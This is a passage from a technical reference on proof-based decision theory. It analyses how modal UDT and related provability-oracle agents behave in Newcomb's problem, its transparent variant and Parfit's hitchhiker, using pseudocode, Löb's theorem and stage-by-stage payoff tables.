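| Stage | Test 1: □¬p | Test 2: □p | Test 3: □(p → p) | Action | Payoff |
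|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | one-boxes | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | fails | succeeds | succeeds | two-boxes | $1,000 |
| 2 | fails | fails | succeeds | one-boxes | $1,000,000 |
| 3 and later | fails | fails | succeeds | one-boxes | $1,000,000 |

At stage 0 there are no earlier stages, so every test succeeds and the agent acts on the first, which makes it one-box. At stage 1 the first test fails because the agent one-boxed at stage 0. The second test succeeds, so the agent two-boxes. By stage 2 the agent has both one-boxed and two-boxed, so the first two tests, which are about the impossible payoff, both fail. The agent acts on the third test at stage 2 and at every later stage.

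The late stages describe what really happens, so the agent one-boxes. PA can't prove this, because p is false at stage 1. PA+1 can't prove it either, since it proves only what holds from stage 1 on, but PA+2 can.

The only exception is stage 1, where □⊥ is false and □□⊥ is true, so PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. The agent two-boxes if and only if this is the case. In the same situation, as the previous section described, the oracle agent takes the second action on its list whatever the payoffs are. The verdict therefore doesn't need the full assumption that PA is sound. It is enough that PA+1 is consistent, because then PA doesn't prove □⊥.

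Other versions of the agent also one-box, but proving that they do can require a different system. An agent that tries two-boxing first starts by testing □p, which says that PA proves the agent one-boxes. It two-boxes if the test succeeds and ends up one-boxing if the test fails. Its formula is therefore p ↔ ¬□p, which is Gödel's sentence. PA+1 proves that this agent one-boxes.

Removing the two impossible payoffs from the original list has a larger effect. An agent that tries one-boxing first now begins with the test that always succeeds, so it one-boxes at every stage, and PA proves that it does. *From halting oracles to modal logic* analyzes an agent of this kind in a world that pays 10 for the first action and 5 for the second, where PA also proves that the agent takes the better action.

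None of this affects the payoff here, because the predictor runs the agent and doesn't have to prove anything about it.

### What Löb's theorem contributes

Neither one-boxing argument uses Löb's theorem. The correct payoffs follow from the code of U, and soundness rules out incorrect ones. The theorem explains why the agent needs the chicken rule or an impossible payoff at the top of its list.

Benson-Tilsen argues that, by Löb's theorem, an agent will avoid an action unless it is committed to taking that action if it provably avoids it. For example, an agent that two-boxes whenever PA proves that it won't one-box will two-box.

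1. PA can read this rule in the agent's code. It therefore proves "if PA proves A() ≠ 1, then A() = 2", and so it also proves "if PA proves A() ≠ 1, then A() ≠ 1".
2. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A() ≠ 1.
3. PA is sound, so the agent two-boxes and gets $1,000.

The amount in box B doesn't appear anywhere in this argument.

An agent can follow such a rule without anyone intending it, as with the agent that took the $5 bill instead of the $10 bill. In Newcomb's problem, that agent would take both boxes if the first payoff it tested was $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing.

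The chicken rule reverses the implication in step 1. For the oracle agent, PA proves "if PA proves A() ≠ 1, then A() = 1", and Löb's theorem does not apply to that statement. In the abstract of a 2014 MIRI report, Benson-Tilsen calls playing chicken "the only way to guarantee optimal behavior" for the simple agents the report covers. Some agents without the rule still one-box in this U because they happen to test payoffs in a favorable order. But Benson-Tilsen's argument applies to any action for which the agent lacks the rule, and some world program gives that action the largest payoff.

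A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* used the reversed implication to show that if S proves that the agent won't take the first action the chicken rule checks, then S is inconsistent. S can prove that this proof exists and, from the agent's code, that the agent then takes the action. S therefore proves both that the agent takes the action and that it doesn't. The commenter thought that the proof extended to the second action, but another reader could prove only a weaker result there. If S proves that the agent won't take the second action, then adding the axiom that S is consistent makes S inconsistent. Neither result requires soundness or Löb's theorem, only the basic facts about provability that are also used to prove the theorem.

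Nisan Stiennon, posting as Nisan (2012), used these results to write out the theory in full in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*. His agent is a formula of arithmetic instead of a program with an oracle. It plays chicken first, then takes one of its two actions if PA proves that action better, and otherwise takes the other. Suppose the first action yields *a* and the second yields *b*. Stiennon proves, without using Löb's theorem, that the agent takes the first action if and only if *a* is greater than *b*, assuming only that PA+1 is consistent. Newcomb's problem has this form when the predictor runs the agent, with *a* = 1,000,000 for one-boxing and *b* = 1,000 for two-boxing.

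Nisan used the theorem in his first proof that two copies of the agent cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Slepnev objected that a properly defined agent shouldn't need it. Nisan then found a proof that avoids the theorem without changing the agent. It considers three cases: PA is inconsistent, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and PA+1 is consistent. These cases correspond to stage 0, stage 1 and the later stages in the table for modal UDT. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent has to establish that the two players act alike, which is immediate in Newcomb's problem because both calls in U are to A.

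### Does the code give the answer away?

It is fair to ask whether writing A() in both places has already solved the problem. Nobody labels the parts of the real world that depend on a person's decision. *Controlling Constant Programs*, in which Nesov argues that an agent should work out such dependencies for itself, includes a version of Newcomb's problem that removes the label:

```
def U2():
    box_a = 1000
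    box_b = 0 if A2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box_a + box_b if A() == 2 else box_b
```

The predictor now runs A2, a program that always returns the same number as A but may be written completely differently. Someone who looks for A in the code finds it only in the last line, where the agent makes its choice, and could conclude that the contents of box B don't depend on the agent.

A comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* gives a more precise version of this worry. The theory is supposed to explain how the world depends on the agent. One way to construct the alternatives is to replace every instance of the agent in the world with something else, but anyone who can find all those instances has "already solved the problem", since finding them is the hard part.

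A reply under the same post points out that the oracle agent doesn't need to be told where its copies are. The one-boxing argument uses U only to get the two correct payoffs. If S proves that another world program U′ returns the same payoff as U, even if U′ looks completely different, then S also proves the same two payoffs for U′, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. For U2, a proof that A2() = A() is enough. Commenting on cousin_it's modal version of the agent, Demski listed as one of its advantages that it treats any provably equivalent program as a copy of itself, without first having to identify itself in the world.

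The same reasoning works in the other direction. U is provably equivalent to a program with no predictor in it:

```
def U3():
    return 1000000 if A() == 1 else 1000
```

For a proof-searching agent, Newcomb's problem is therefore the same as a choice between a million dollars and a thousand. The only difficulty is proving that A2 is equivalent to A, which the provability oracle does immediately. An agent with a limited search might run out of time before it found the proof.

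A reader suggested making the search for copies explicit. For every call in U, the agent would try to prove that the call returns the same value as A(). It would then substitute a candidate action for every call it had proved equal and see what U returned. The reader hoped that such an agent could predict its own choice without contradiction, which the oracle agent can't do. Another commenter agreed that this would work if every step was valid, but thought the instruction to check "every call" was the weakest part. In U2, an agent that missed the call to A2 would two-box, because it would vary only the last line, where two-boxing always adds $1,000.

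The oracle agent, by contrast, gives up if S can't prove anything that links A2 to A, even if A2 in fact predicts the agent perfectly. Without such a link, S can't prove whether box B is full when the agent takes it, so neither action has a provable payoff.

The reply deals with the worry about labels, but the verdict still depends on the strong assumption that the predictor's accuracy can be proved from the description of the world. Nozick's predictor has only an excellent record, which doesn't prove that she is right this time.

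### Both boxes still hold $1,000 more

A causal theorist can accept all these proofs and still recommend taking both boxes, because the contents are already fixed and both boxes together hold $1,000 more than box B alone.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends this reasoning in a discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. His example has transparent boxes, but the argument is the same. He argues that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though almost everyone who irrationally takes one box leaves with a million dollars.

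The dialogue *Newcomb University* replaces the boxes with an electrical outlet. If the outlet's network predicted that a person would touch it, the outlet gives a shock when touched and a worse shock when not touched. If the network predicted no touch, the outlet plays a pleasant melody when touched and otherwise does nothing. The outlet's program is already set when the person decides, so touching it is better in either case. Yet if the prediction is right, people who touch the outlet get a shock and people who leave it alone get nothing.

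Another of Nesov's programs in *Controlling Constant Programs* can express the causal argument in code. The action is now an input:

```
def W(action):
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 0 if A2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box_a + box_b if action == 2 else box_b
```

Whatever A2 returns, W(2) is exactly 1,000 more than W(1), as the causal theorist correctly says. Nesov considers this way of writing the problem misleading because it draws attention to the dependence on the input and away from the equally important dependence on A2. He instead passes A() as the input and treats W(A()) as a program with no inputs. This program is equivalent to U2, and a proof-searching agent one-boxes on it.

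The causal theorist changes the input to W and leaves the output of A2 fixed. The proof-searching agent works out what follows from A() = 1 and from A() = 2, and the output of A2 changes with the assumption. The agent never evaluates the case where it takes both boxes while box B is full, because S proves that this doesn't happen.

The disagreement is about which comparison should guide a choice, and no theorem about U can settle that. PA proves "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000", but the premise is false for an agent that one-boxes. The causal theorist can object that when people wonder what they would get if they took both boxes, they mean to keep the past as it is and change only the act, which is not what this implication expresses. Soares and Fallenstein present proof search as one of two attempts to formalize reasoning about logically impossible suppositions. Someone who thinks good decisions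 require a different kind of supposition can accept the formal results but reject their use as a guide to choice.

The program also omits the fact that the predictor acts first, which the causal argument depends on. If she instead filled box B after the agent chose, according to that choice, the payoffs would be the same and U would describe the situation just as well. A causal theorist would then take one box, because the choice would cause the million to appear. U doesn't distinguish the two situations, so an agent that reasons only about U must act the same way in both.

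Defenders of the proof-based approach can respond that the agent's choice is as fixed as the contents of the box, because A is deterministic and its code already determines what it will return. Nesov explains that the agent can still control the outcome because, although it usually can't infer in advance whether "A() = 1" is true, it makes the statement true or false by deciding. The same decision determines what A2 returns, so a deterministic agent might reasonably treat the prediction as depending on its choice. A causal theorist can still disagree, since the agent's decision has no physical effect on a box that was filled yesterday.

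Readers suggested giving the agent a small chance of acting at random as one remedy for spurious proofs, but this also raises the choice between the two comparisons. In the discussion under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev pointed out that U calls A twice, so the result depends on whether the two calls go wrong together. If they do, an agent that one-boxes by accident always finds a full box and one that two-boxes by accident always finds an empty one, so one-boxing looks better. If they go wrong independently, an accidental change in the choice carries no information about the prediction, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more on average, however small the chance of an accident.

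Both sides of the debate agree that one-boxers end up richer. In this U, any program that returns 1 gets $1,000,000 and any program that returns 2 gets $1,000, regardless of how it reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a way of deciding by how well it works out for the agent, and by that standard one-boxing is better. Schwarz holds that one-boxing is irrational even though it makes people richer.

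## Newcomb's problem with a predictor that searches for proofs

Modal UDT one-boxes when the predictor runs its code, but PA doesn't prove that it does. This costs the agent nothing as long as the predictor gets her answer by running it. Suppose instead that she reads the agent's source code and asks a provability oracle whether PA proves that the agent one-boxes. She fills box B if PA proves it and leaves the box empty otherwise:

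```
def U():
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 1000000 if PA proves "A() == 1" else 0   # the prediction
    return box_b if A() == 1 else box_a + box_b      # the choice
```

Only the line with the prediction has changed. The agent also searches for proofs in PA, so it and the predictor use the same axioms. Being updateless again makes no difference.

If PA is sound, the predictor never fills the box for an agent that two-boxes. Her only possible mistake is to leave the box empty for an agent that one-boxes when PA can't prove that it does. A program that simply returns 1 gets the million, because PA proves that it returns 1.

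### A program corrects a proof

Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff had written a program that works out whether two agents described by provability logic cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. In February 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares extended it to modal UDT. Modal UDT took only a few lines of code, with a loop over actions inside a loop over outcomes, so it was easy to try on different problems.

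One of the problems they tried was Newcomb's problem with the proof-searching predictor. According to the program, modal UDT takes its default action, whichever action that is. Fallenstein and Soares thought they had already proved a different result on a whiteboard, so they rechecked their proof and found a mistake. The corrected proof gave the same result as the program.

Such a mistake is easy to make by hand, because each test the agent runs refers to all the others. Provability logic in general can also be hard for computers. *A primer on provability logic* notes that deciding whether GL proves a formula is PSPACE-complete, which means no fast general method is known. But a single agent in a single world requires only the chain of worlds, which a program can fill in quickly.

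### Trying one-boxing first

The agent is the same as in the previous section. It has four outcomes on its list, from $1,001,000 down to $0, and tries one-boxing first. Box B is full exactly if □p is true, where p again means "the agent one-boxes", so it is full at a stage if the agent one-boxed at every earlier stage. A test of whether an action has a given payoff succeeds at a stage if the action had that payoff at every earlier stage where the agent took it, or if the agent had not taken it before.

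This table and the others in this section are this reference's own calculations.

| Stage | First test to succeed | Action | Box B | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one-boxing yields $1,001,000 | one-boxes | full | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | two-boxing yields $1,001,000 | two-boxes | full | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | two-boxing yields $1,001,000 | two-boxes | empty | $1,000 |
| 3 | one-boxing yields $1,000,000 | one-boxes | empty | $0 |
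| 4 and later | none | default | empty | $0 or $1,000 |

By stage 4, one-boxing has paid both $1,000,000 and $0, and two-boxing has paid both $1,001,000 and $1,000. No statement that assigns a single payoff to either action holds at every earlier stage, so every test fails and the agent takes its default action. A test that fails at one stage also fails at all later stages, so the agent takes its default action in reality too. The table matches Fallenstein and Soares's program.

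The agent two-boxed at stage 1, so PA doesn't prove that it one-boxes, and the box is empty whichever default the agent has. The agent gets $0 if its default is one-boxing and $1,000 if its default is two-boxing. Choosing one-boxing as the default with Newcomb's problem in mind would therefore lower the agent's payoff.

### The search for $1,001,000

The trouble begins at stage 1, which describes what would happen if PA were consistent but proved its own inconsistency. PA would then prove that the agent one-boxes, because the agent does so at stage 0, so the predictor would fill the box. The agent would also find a spurious proof that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, and it would take both boxes.

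None of this happens if PA is sound. But PA can't rule it out, so PA can't prove that the agent one-boxes, and the real predictor leaves the box empty.

The predictor fills the box for exactly those agents that PA can prove will never get $1,001,000. To get this impossible payoff, an agent would have to two-box even though PA proves that it one-boxes. PA can rule this out only by proving "if PA proves that the agent one-boxes, then the agent one-boxes". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the agent one-boxes, so the predictor fills the box.

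Removing $1,001,000 from the agent's list solves the problem if the agent tries one-boxing first. The agent then starts by testing whether one-boxing yields $1,000,000. This test succeeds at stage 0, where the agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000, so it succeeds at every later stage too. PA proves that this agent one-boxes, and the agent gets the million. However, although keeping the impossible payoff on the list costs the agent a million dollars here, modal UDT uses that payoff to guard against spurious proofs.

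The oracle agent, which has an explicit chicken rule, also fails when its formal system is PA. At stage 1 it two-boxes under the chicken rule and gets $1,001,000. At stage 2 the apparent payoffs are $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,001,000 for two-boxing, so it two-boxes again, but the box is now empty and it gets $1,000. From stage 3 on, two-boxing has no provable payoff, and the agent gives up.

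### Trying two-boxing first

The result that modal UDT takes its default action depends on the order in which it tries the actions. The next table is for an agent that has the same four outcomes but tries two-boxing before one-boxing.

| Stage | First test to succeed | Action | Box B | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | two-boxing yields $1,001,000 | two-boxes | full | $1,001,000 |
| 1 | two-boxing yields $1,001,000 | two-boxes | empty | $1,000 |
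| 2 | one-boxing yields $1,001,000 | one-boxes | empty | $0 |
| 3 and later | one-boxing yields $0 | one-boxes | empty | $0 |

This agent one-boxes, finds the box empty and gets nothing. Its default action doesn't matter, because the test for whether one-boxing yields $0 always succeeds. The agent has no proof that two-boxing yields any particular amount, since two-boxing paid $1,001,000 at stage 0 and $1,000 at stage 1. It therefore goes down its list to the worst outcome, $0, and takes the action that provably leads to it.

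Removing $1,001,000 from the list doesn't help this agent. At stage 0 every test succeeds, so the agent takes the first action it tries, which is two-boxing. PA therefore can't prove that the agent one-boxes, whatever happens at later stages.

Two-boxing always pays at least $1,000, and PA can prove this from the code of U. Modal UDT can't use that fact to avoid getting nothing, because it looks only for proofs of exact payoffs. If it looked instead for proofs that an action yields *at least* a given amount, then from some stage on, the best bound it could prove would be $1,000 for two-boxing. It would take both boxes and get $1,000 regardless of the order and its default, but it would still not get the million.

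### If the predictor finds no proof

In both tables, PA proves neither that the agent one-boxes nor that it two-boxes. The payoff therefore depends on what the predictor does when she has no proof either way. The program above tells her to leave the box empty. A more lenient predictor would fill the box unless PA proved that the agent two-boxes:

```
box_b = 0 if PA proves "A() == 2" else 1000000
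```

On the chain of worlds, the box is now full at a stage if the agent one-boxed at *some* earlier stage. Modal UDT with one-boxing first does remarkably well:

| Stage | First test to succeed | Action | Box B | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one-boxing yields $1,001,000 | one-boxes | empty | $0 |
| 1 and later | two-boxing yields $1,001,000 | two-boxes | full | $1,001,000 |

This time the agent really gets $1,001,000, more than a program that always one-boxes. It one-boxes only if PA is inconsistent, so a PA proof that it two-boxes would give a PA proof that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The predictor empties the box only if she finds a proof that the agent two-boxes, so the box stays full. If the agent tries two-boxing first, it takes its default action at stage 4, and the box is again full. It then gets $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, depending on whether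 that action is one-boxing or two-boxing.

These two rules are equivalent for a predictor that is always right, because exactly one of "the agent one-boxes" and "the agent two-boxes" is true. With a predictor that relies on PA, the rules give the agent very different problems, so an informal description such as "the predictor works out what the agent will do" doesn't specify which problem the agent faces.

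### Simpler agents that get the million

An agent can get the million from the original, strict predictor without one-boxing unconditionally. It can search for a proof of one favourable statement, one-box if it finds the proof, and otherwise two-box. Such an agent is *one-sided*, because it never looks for a reason to two-box.

One such agent one-boxes if PA proves "if I one-box, I get $1,000,000". An agent that one-boxes gets the million if and only if the box is full, so this statement is equivalent to p → □p. PA can prove it as follows.

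1. Suppose the agent one-boxes. By its own rule, it does this only if PA proves the statement.
2. PA can check any given proof, so PA also proves that PA proves the statement.
3. PA can read the agent's rule in its source code. It therefore proves that the agent one-boxes, and the box is full.

The argument assumes that the agent one-boxes and derives that the box is full. PA can carry out each step, so it proves the implication the agent was looking for, "if the agent one-boxes, the box is full". The agent finds this proof and one-boxes, and PA can prove that it does, so the predictor fills the box. The argument uses only basic facts about provability, such as □φ → □□φ, and does not need Löb's theorem.

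Another agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that the box is full. The box is full if and only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes, so the agent's formula is p ↔ □□p. This is circular, because the agent's action depends on a proof about the predictor, whose action depends on a proof about the agent. It might seem equally coherent for neither proof to exist, in which case the agent would two-box and the box would be empty.

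Löb's theorem rules out that possibility. If PA proves p, then PA proves that it proves p, and the agent's rule makes it one-box. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □p → p. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves p, so the agent one-boxes and the box is full. Barasz and colleagues use the same pattern of argument in the prisoner's dilemma for FairBot, an agent that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates.

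A small change to the rule makes Löb's theorem unnecessary again. Suppose the agent one-boxes if PA proves "if the box is full, I one-box". Its formula is p ↔ □(□p → p). A lemma of James Payor covers this kind of statement. If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. Critch's *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) explains the lemma using a group of people, where x is the statement that everyone in the group cooperates.

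The proof the agent needs is short. If PA proves that the agent one-boxes, it also proves the weaker statement "if the box is full, the agent one-boxes", and by its rule the agent then one-boxes. The box is full exactly when PA proves that the agent one-boxes, so if the box is full, the agent one-boxes. PA can prove this statement by the same argument, and it is the statement the agent searches for, so the agent one-boxes and the box is full.

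### What the maximising agent gains and loses

The table compares these agents with modal UDT and a program that always one-boxes. Modal UDT tries one-boxing first and has all four outcomes on its list. The last two columns cover worlds without a predictor, where the code of U fixes the contents of box B.

| Agent | Predictor searches for proofs | Predictor runs the agent | Box B always full | Box B always empty |
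|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal UDT | $0 or $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| One-boxes if it proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| One-boxes if it proves that the box is full | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| One-boxes if it proves "if the box is full, I one-box" | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Always one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

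Modal UDT is the only agent in the table that correctly takes the extra $1,000 when the box is always full. The others take only the million. The agent that looks for a proof of "if the box is full, I one-box" also does badly when the box is always empty. PA proves the statement trivially because its premise is false, so the agent one-boxes and gets nothing.

Like the program that always one-boxes, the one-sided agents do well partly because they were designed for Newcomb's problem, whereas modal UDT can work from any list of actions and outcomes. Still, because modal UDT always looks for something better, it gains $1,000 in one column and loses at least $999,000 in another.

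### Why the problem is not fair

The problem isn't fair, because two agents that take the same action can get different payoffs. Modal UDT with one-boxing first and a one-boxing default takes only box B and gets $0, while a program that always returns 1 also takes only box B but gets $1,000,000.

The difference arises because p now also appears in the world's formula as □p, and two statements can both be true when PA proves only one of them. For example, an agent that one-boxes if and only if PA is consistent does one-box, but PA can't prove this without proving its own consistency, so the agent finds the box empty.

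This unfairness has limits. *A primer on provability logic* explains that if GL proves two formulas equivalent, one can replace the other even inside a box. The predictor therefore can't reward one agent and punish another if PA proves that they act alike. An agent's programming language, code style and reasons matter to her only if they affect what PA can prove about its action.

This failure doesn't contradict the optimality result for modal UDT, which covers only provably fair problems. A cleverer agent of the same general kind couldn't always do better either. In a mirror-image problem, the predictor fills the box if and only if PA proves that the agent *two-boxes*, so a program that always two-boxes gets $1,001,000. To find a full box in both problems, an agent would have to provably one-box in the original and provably two-box in the mirror image.

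No agent that uses only a PA provability oracle can win both the original problem and its mirror image. At stage 0 the oracle answers yes to every question, whatever the world program is, so the agent takes the same action in both problems at that stage. If it one-boxes, PA can't prove that it two-boxes in the mirror-image problem, and if it two-boxes, PA can't prove that it one-boxes in the original. A program that compares the text of U with a stored copy of each problem could win both, but only because its author had anticipated them.

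Modal UDT loses because the predictor requires a proof and PA can prove too little about modal UDT. This doesn't make the loss the predictor's fault, since predicting people by reasoning about them is no stranger than predicting them by running exact copies, and is arguably closer to Nozick's story. An agent that expected to meet such a predictor would have good reason to make its one-boxing easy to prove. Critch (2022) argues that in games with readable source code, some programs can give others an incentive to be legible, and the predictor here creates the same incentive.

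Modal UDT can't respond to that incentive. It evaluates what follows from each of its actions, but the contents of the box depend on what PA can prove about the agent's whole procedure. Changing the default from one-boxing to two-boxing gains $1,000, but getting the million requires a different search. Giving the predictor stronger axioms doesn't always help either. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes a world in which a predictor with far stronger axioms still fails to predict a version of modal UDT that strengthens its own axioms after each failed search.

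## Transparent Newcomb and Parfit's hitchhiker

In the problems so far, the agent learns nothing useful before choosing. In the *transparent Newcomb problem*, box B is transparent too, so the agent can see whether it holds the million. The agent's choice may now depend on what it sees, so the predictor has to specify what the agent sees when she predicts whether it will one-box. In the usual version, which appears in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), she fills box B if she predicts that the agent would take only box B on seeing both boxes full, and leaves it empty otherwise.

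Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* notes that no predictor can follow the rule "fill the box exactly when the agent ends up one-boxing" for every possible agent. A contrary agent that two-boxes when box B is full and one-boxes when it is empty makes her break the rule whether or not she fills the box. The usual version avoids this problem. She leaves the box empty, the contrary agent takes only that box and gets nothing, and her prediction that it would two-box if the box were full is still correct.

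In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveler with no money on hand is dying in the desert. A selfish driver offers a ride to town in return for payment on arrival. The driver is very good at telling whether people mean what they say; in *Parfit's Hitchhiker* he is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who reads facial microexpressions. Once in town, a selfish traveler has no reason to pay. The driver foresees this and leaves such a traveler behind.

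### Observations as inputs

To write either problem as a program, we have to let A take an input that represents what the agent sees. With 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, transparent Newcomb becomes:

```
def U():
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 1000000 if A(full) == 1 else 0          # the prediction
    seen = full if box_b > 0 else empty
    return box_b if A(seen) == 1 else box_a + box_b # the choice
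```

The inputs `full` and `empty` are only labels, since the predictor runs A on `full` before she has put anything in box B. If A returns 2, she leaves the box empty, and the agent never sees a full box outside her prediction.

A policy assigns an action to each of the two observations, so there are four policies:

| On a full box | On an empty box | What the agent sees | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
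| one-box | one-box | full | $1,000,000 |
| one-box | two-box | full | $1,000,000 |
| two-box | one-box | empty | $0 |
| two-box | two-box | empty | $1,000 |

One-boxing on a full box yields $1,000,000 whatever the agent would do with an empty one. No policy yields $1,001,000.

For the hitchhiker, suppose that survival is worth $1,000,000 to the traveler and that the ride costs $1,000:

```
def U():
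    if A(in_town) != pay: return 0                  # the driver's prediction
    return 999000 if A(in_town) == pay else 1000000 # the choice in town
```

The program reaches its last line only if A(in_town) is "pay", so U never returns $1,000,000, the payoff for being rescued without paying. As in transparent Newcomb, the agent acts after learning how someone responded to a prediction of that act. The hitchhiker problem is slightly simpler because a traveler left in the desert has nothing to decide. This leaves one observation and two policies, with payoffs of $999,000 for paying and $0 for refusing.

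### Searching over policies

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, published a version of modal UDT that searches over policies instead of actions. In the notation used here, it looks like this:

```
def A(observation):
    for each outcome u, from best to worst:
        for each policy π, in a fixed order:
            if PA proves "A follows π implies U() = u":
                return π(observation)
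    return the default policy's action for this observation
```

"A follows π" means that A(full) = π(full) and A(empty) = π(empty). The agent runs the same search whatever it observes, and uses the observation only at the end to look up its action.

PA can prove all four payoffs in the table from U's code, so if PA is sound, the agent chooses one of the two policies that one-box on a full box, and it gets the million. To trace this choice through the chain of worlds, suppose the agent's list of outcomes begins with the impossible $1,001,000 and the agent tries the policies in the order of the table above.

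| Stage | Action on a full box | Action on an empty box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one-box | one-box | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | one-box | two-box | $1,000,000 |
| 2 | two-box | one-box | $0 |
| 3 | two-box | two-box | $1,000 |
| 4 and later | one-box | one-box | $1,000,000 |

At each of the first four stages, the agent takes the first policy it has not yet followed, because nothing at the earlier stages contradicts the claim that this policy yields $1,001,000. By stage 4 it has followed every policy once, so every such claim has been contradicted. It then finds the proof that its first policy yields $1,000,000. PA+4 proves that this agent one-boxes on a full box, whereas PA+2 was enough for the same kind of agent in the opaque problem. This difference does not affect the outcome, because the predictor runs the agent.

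In Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent first looks for a proof that some policy yields the free ride. It finds none, then proves that paying yields $999,000, so it pays. If it checks paying first, its formula is the same as in the opaque problem, p ↔ □¬p ∨ ¬□p, where p now means "the agent pays in town".

The agent in the table plans to leave $1,000 behind if it ever sees an empty box. This is harmless only because the predictor is perfect. Suppose she is right about A(full) 99% of the time, and let U return the average payoff. One-boxing on both observations is then worth $990,000, one-boxing only on a full box is worth $990,010, and two-boxing on both is worth $11,000. A search over policies that uses these averages as outcomes would choose to one-box only on a full box, for the extra $10. This gain is a small example of a broader pattern. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*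 observes that functional decision theory, which it favors, does better here than in the opaque problem because the agent has more information.

### Choosing one action at a time

An agent could also evaluate its action for each observation separately. On seeing a full box, it would compare A(full) = 1 with A(full) = 2 in the original U, and it would work out A(empty) only on seeing an empty box.

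The oracle agent can get stuck doing this. The agent's formal system S proves from U's code that A(full) = 1 yields $1,000,000. But the payoff for A(full) = 2 depends on A(empty), and is $1,000 if A(empty) = 2 and $0 if A(empty) = 1. The oracle agent needs an exact payoff for every action, so S also has to prove something about A(empty).

Given A(full) = 2, S can often settle what the agent does with an empty box. If A runs the same search for both observations, A(full) and A(empty) satisfy the same equation, so by the fixed point theorem they are provably equal. Two-boxing on a full box then implies two-boxing on an empty one, which pays $1,000, so the agent one-boxes. But if its action on an empty box depended on a question that S could not settle, even given A(full) = 2, the oracle agent would give up in front of a full box, although S proves that one action pays $1,000,000 and the other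 at most $1,000.

Modal UDT doesn't get stuck, because it can act on the single proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. But if its two calls provably return the same action, it can't follow a policy that treats the two observations differently, even though such a policy is sometimes best.

A variant of transparent Newcomb shows this. In Abram Demski's essay *Coherent Care* (2026), the agent sees an empty box, and the predictor would have filled it for an agent that leaves the $1,000 behind even then. In the program, this changes one line:

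```
box_b = 1000000 if A(empty) == 1 else 0
```

The best policy is now to one-box on an empty box and two-box on a full one. The predictor fills the box, and the agent sees that it is full and takes both boxes for $1,001,000. An agent that searches over policies finds this policy. Modal UDT choosing one action at a time one-boxes on both observations and gets $1,000,000. Demski remarks that the many variants of transparent Newcomb make little difference on most theories he knows of, but in this variant the two agents' payoffs differ by $1,000.

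### Agents that update

Most people who saw that the box was full would take that as a fact about the world and consider only what to do with a full box. Neither search above uses the observation this way, but a proof-searching agent can do so by at least two methods.

It can write the contents into the code. On seeing a full box, it replaces the line with the prediction by `box_b = 1000000` and reasons about what is left:

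```
def U_full():
    return 1000000 if A(full) == 1 else 1001000
```

S proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. Both proofs are valid, so the agent two-boxes for the extra $1,000. When the real predictor runs A(full), it therefore gets 2 and leaves the box empty. The agent sees the empty box, rewrites the code again, and takes both boxes for $1,000. A traveler who writes the rescue into the code likewise proves that refusing to pay yields $1,000 more than paying, and so never reaches town.

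The agent can instead leave U unchanged and add "box B is full" to its axioms. Suppose the oracle agent does this, starting from PA.

1. In U, box B is full if and only if A(full) = 1. The strengthened system therefore proves A(full) = 1.
2. It follows that the strengthened system proves A(full) ≠ 2.
3. By the chicken rule, the agent takes an action if its system proves that it won't. It takes both boxes.
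4. The predictor runs A(full), gets 2, and leaves box B empty.

The agent is so sure it will one-box that it two-boxes, and so it never sees a full box.

Step 3 has one exception. The chicken rule checks one-boxing first, so the agent would one-box if the strengthened system also proved A(full) ≠ 1. This happens only if PA alone proves A(full) ≠ 1. If p stands for "the agent one-boxes on a full box", then p ↔ □¬p. This is the formula from the button example, and its solution is □⊥. For this agent, the axiom "box B is full" is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent", which is false if PA is sound.

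With the same axiom, modal UDT's choice depends on which outcomes are on its list and which action it tries first. If the list includes $1,001,000, it two-boxes. If the list omits that outcome and the agent tries one-boxing first, it immediately proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. It then one-boxes, and the predictor fills the box, which makes the axiom true. If the list omits that outcome but the agent tries two-boxing first, it finds a spurious proof that two-boxing yields $1,000,000, because the axiom rules out two-boxing. It then takes both boxes, which makes the axiom false.

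The table compares the main methods. In the second row, the agent uses the same search for both observations.

| What the agent does with its observation | On a full box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up its action in the best policy for U | one-boxes | $1,000,000 |
| Evaluates its actions for that observation in U | one-boxes | $1,000,000 |
| Writes the contents of box B into the code | two-boxes | $1,000 |
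| Adds them as an axiom, with a chicken rule | two-boxes | $1,000 |

All of these agents act on formal proofs, so proof search alone doesn't determine what they do in either problem. An agent's decision depends on whether it keeps the parts of the problem that its observation seems to have made irrelevant. In transparent Newcomb, these parts include the line where the predictor decides whether to fill the box.

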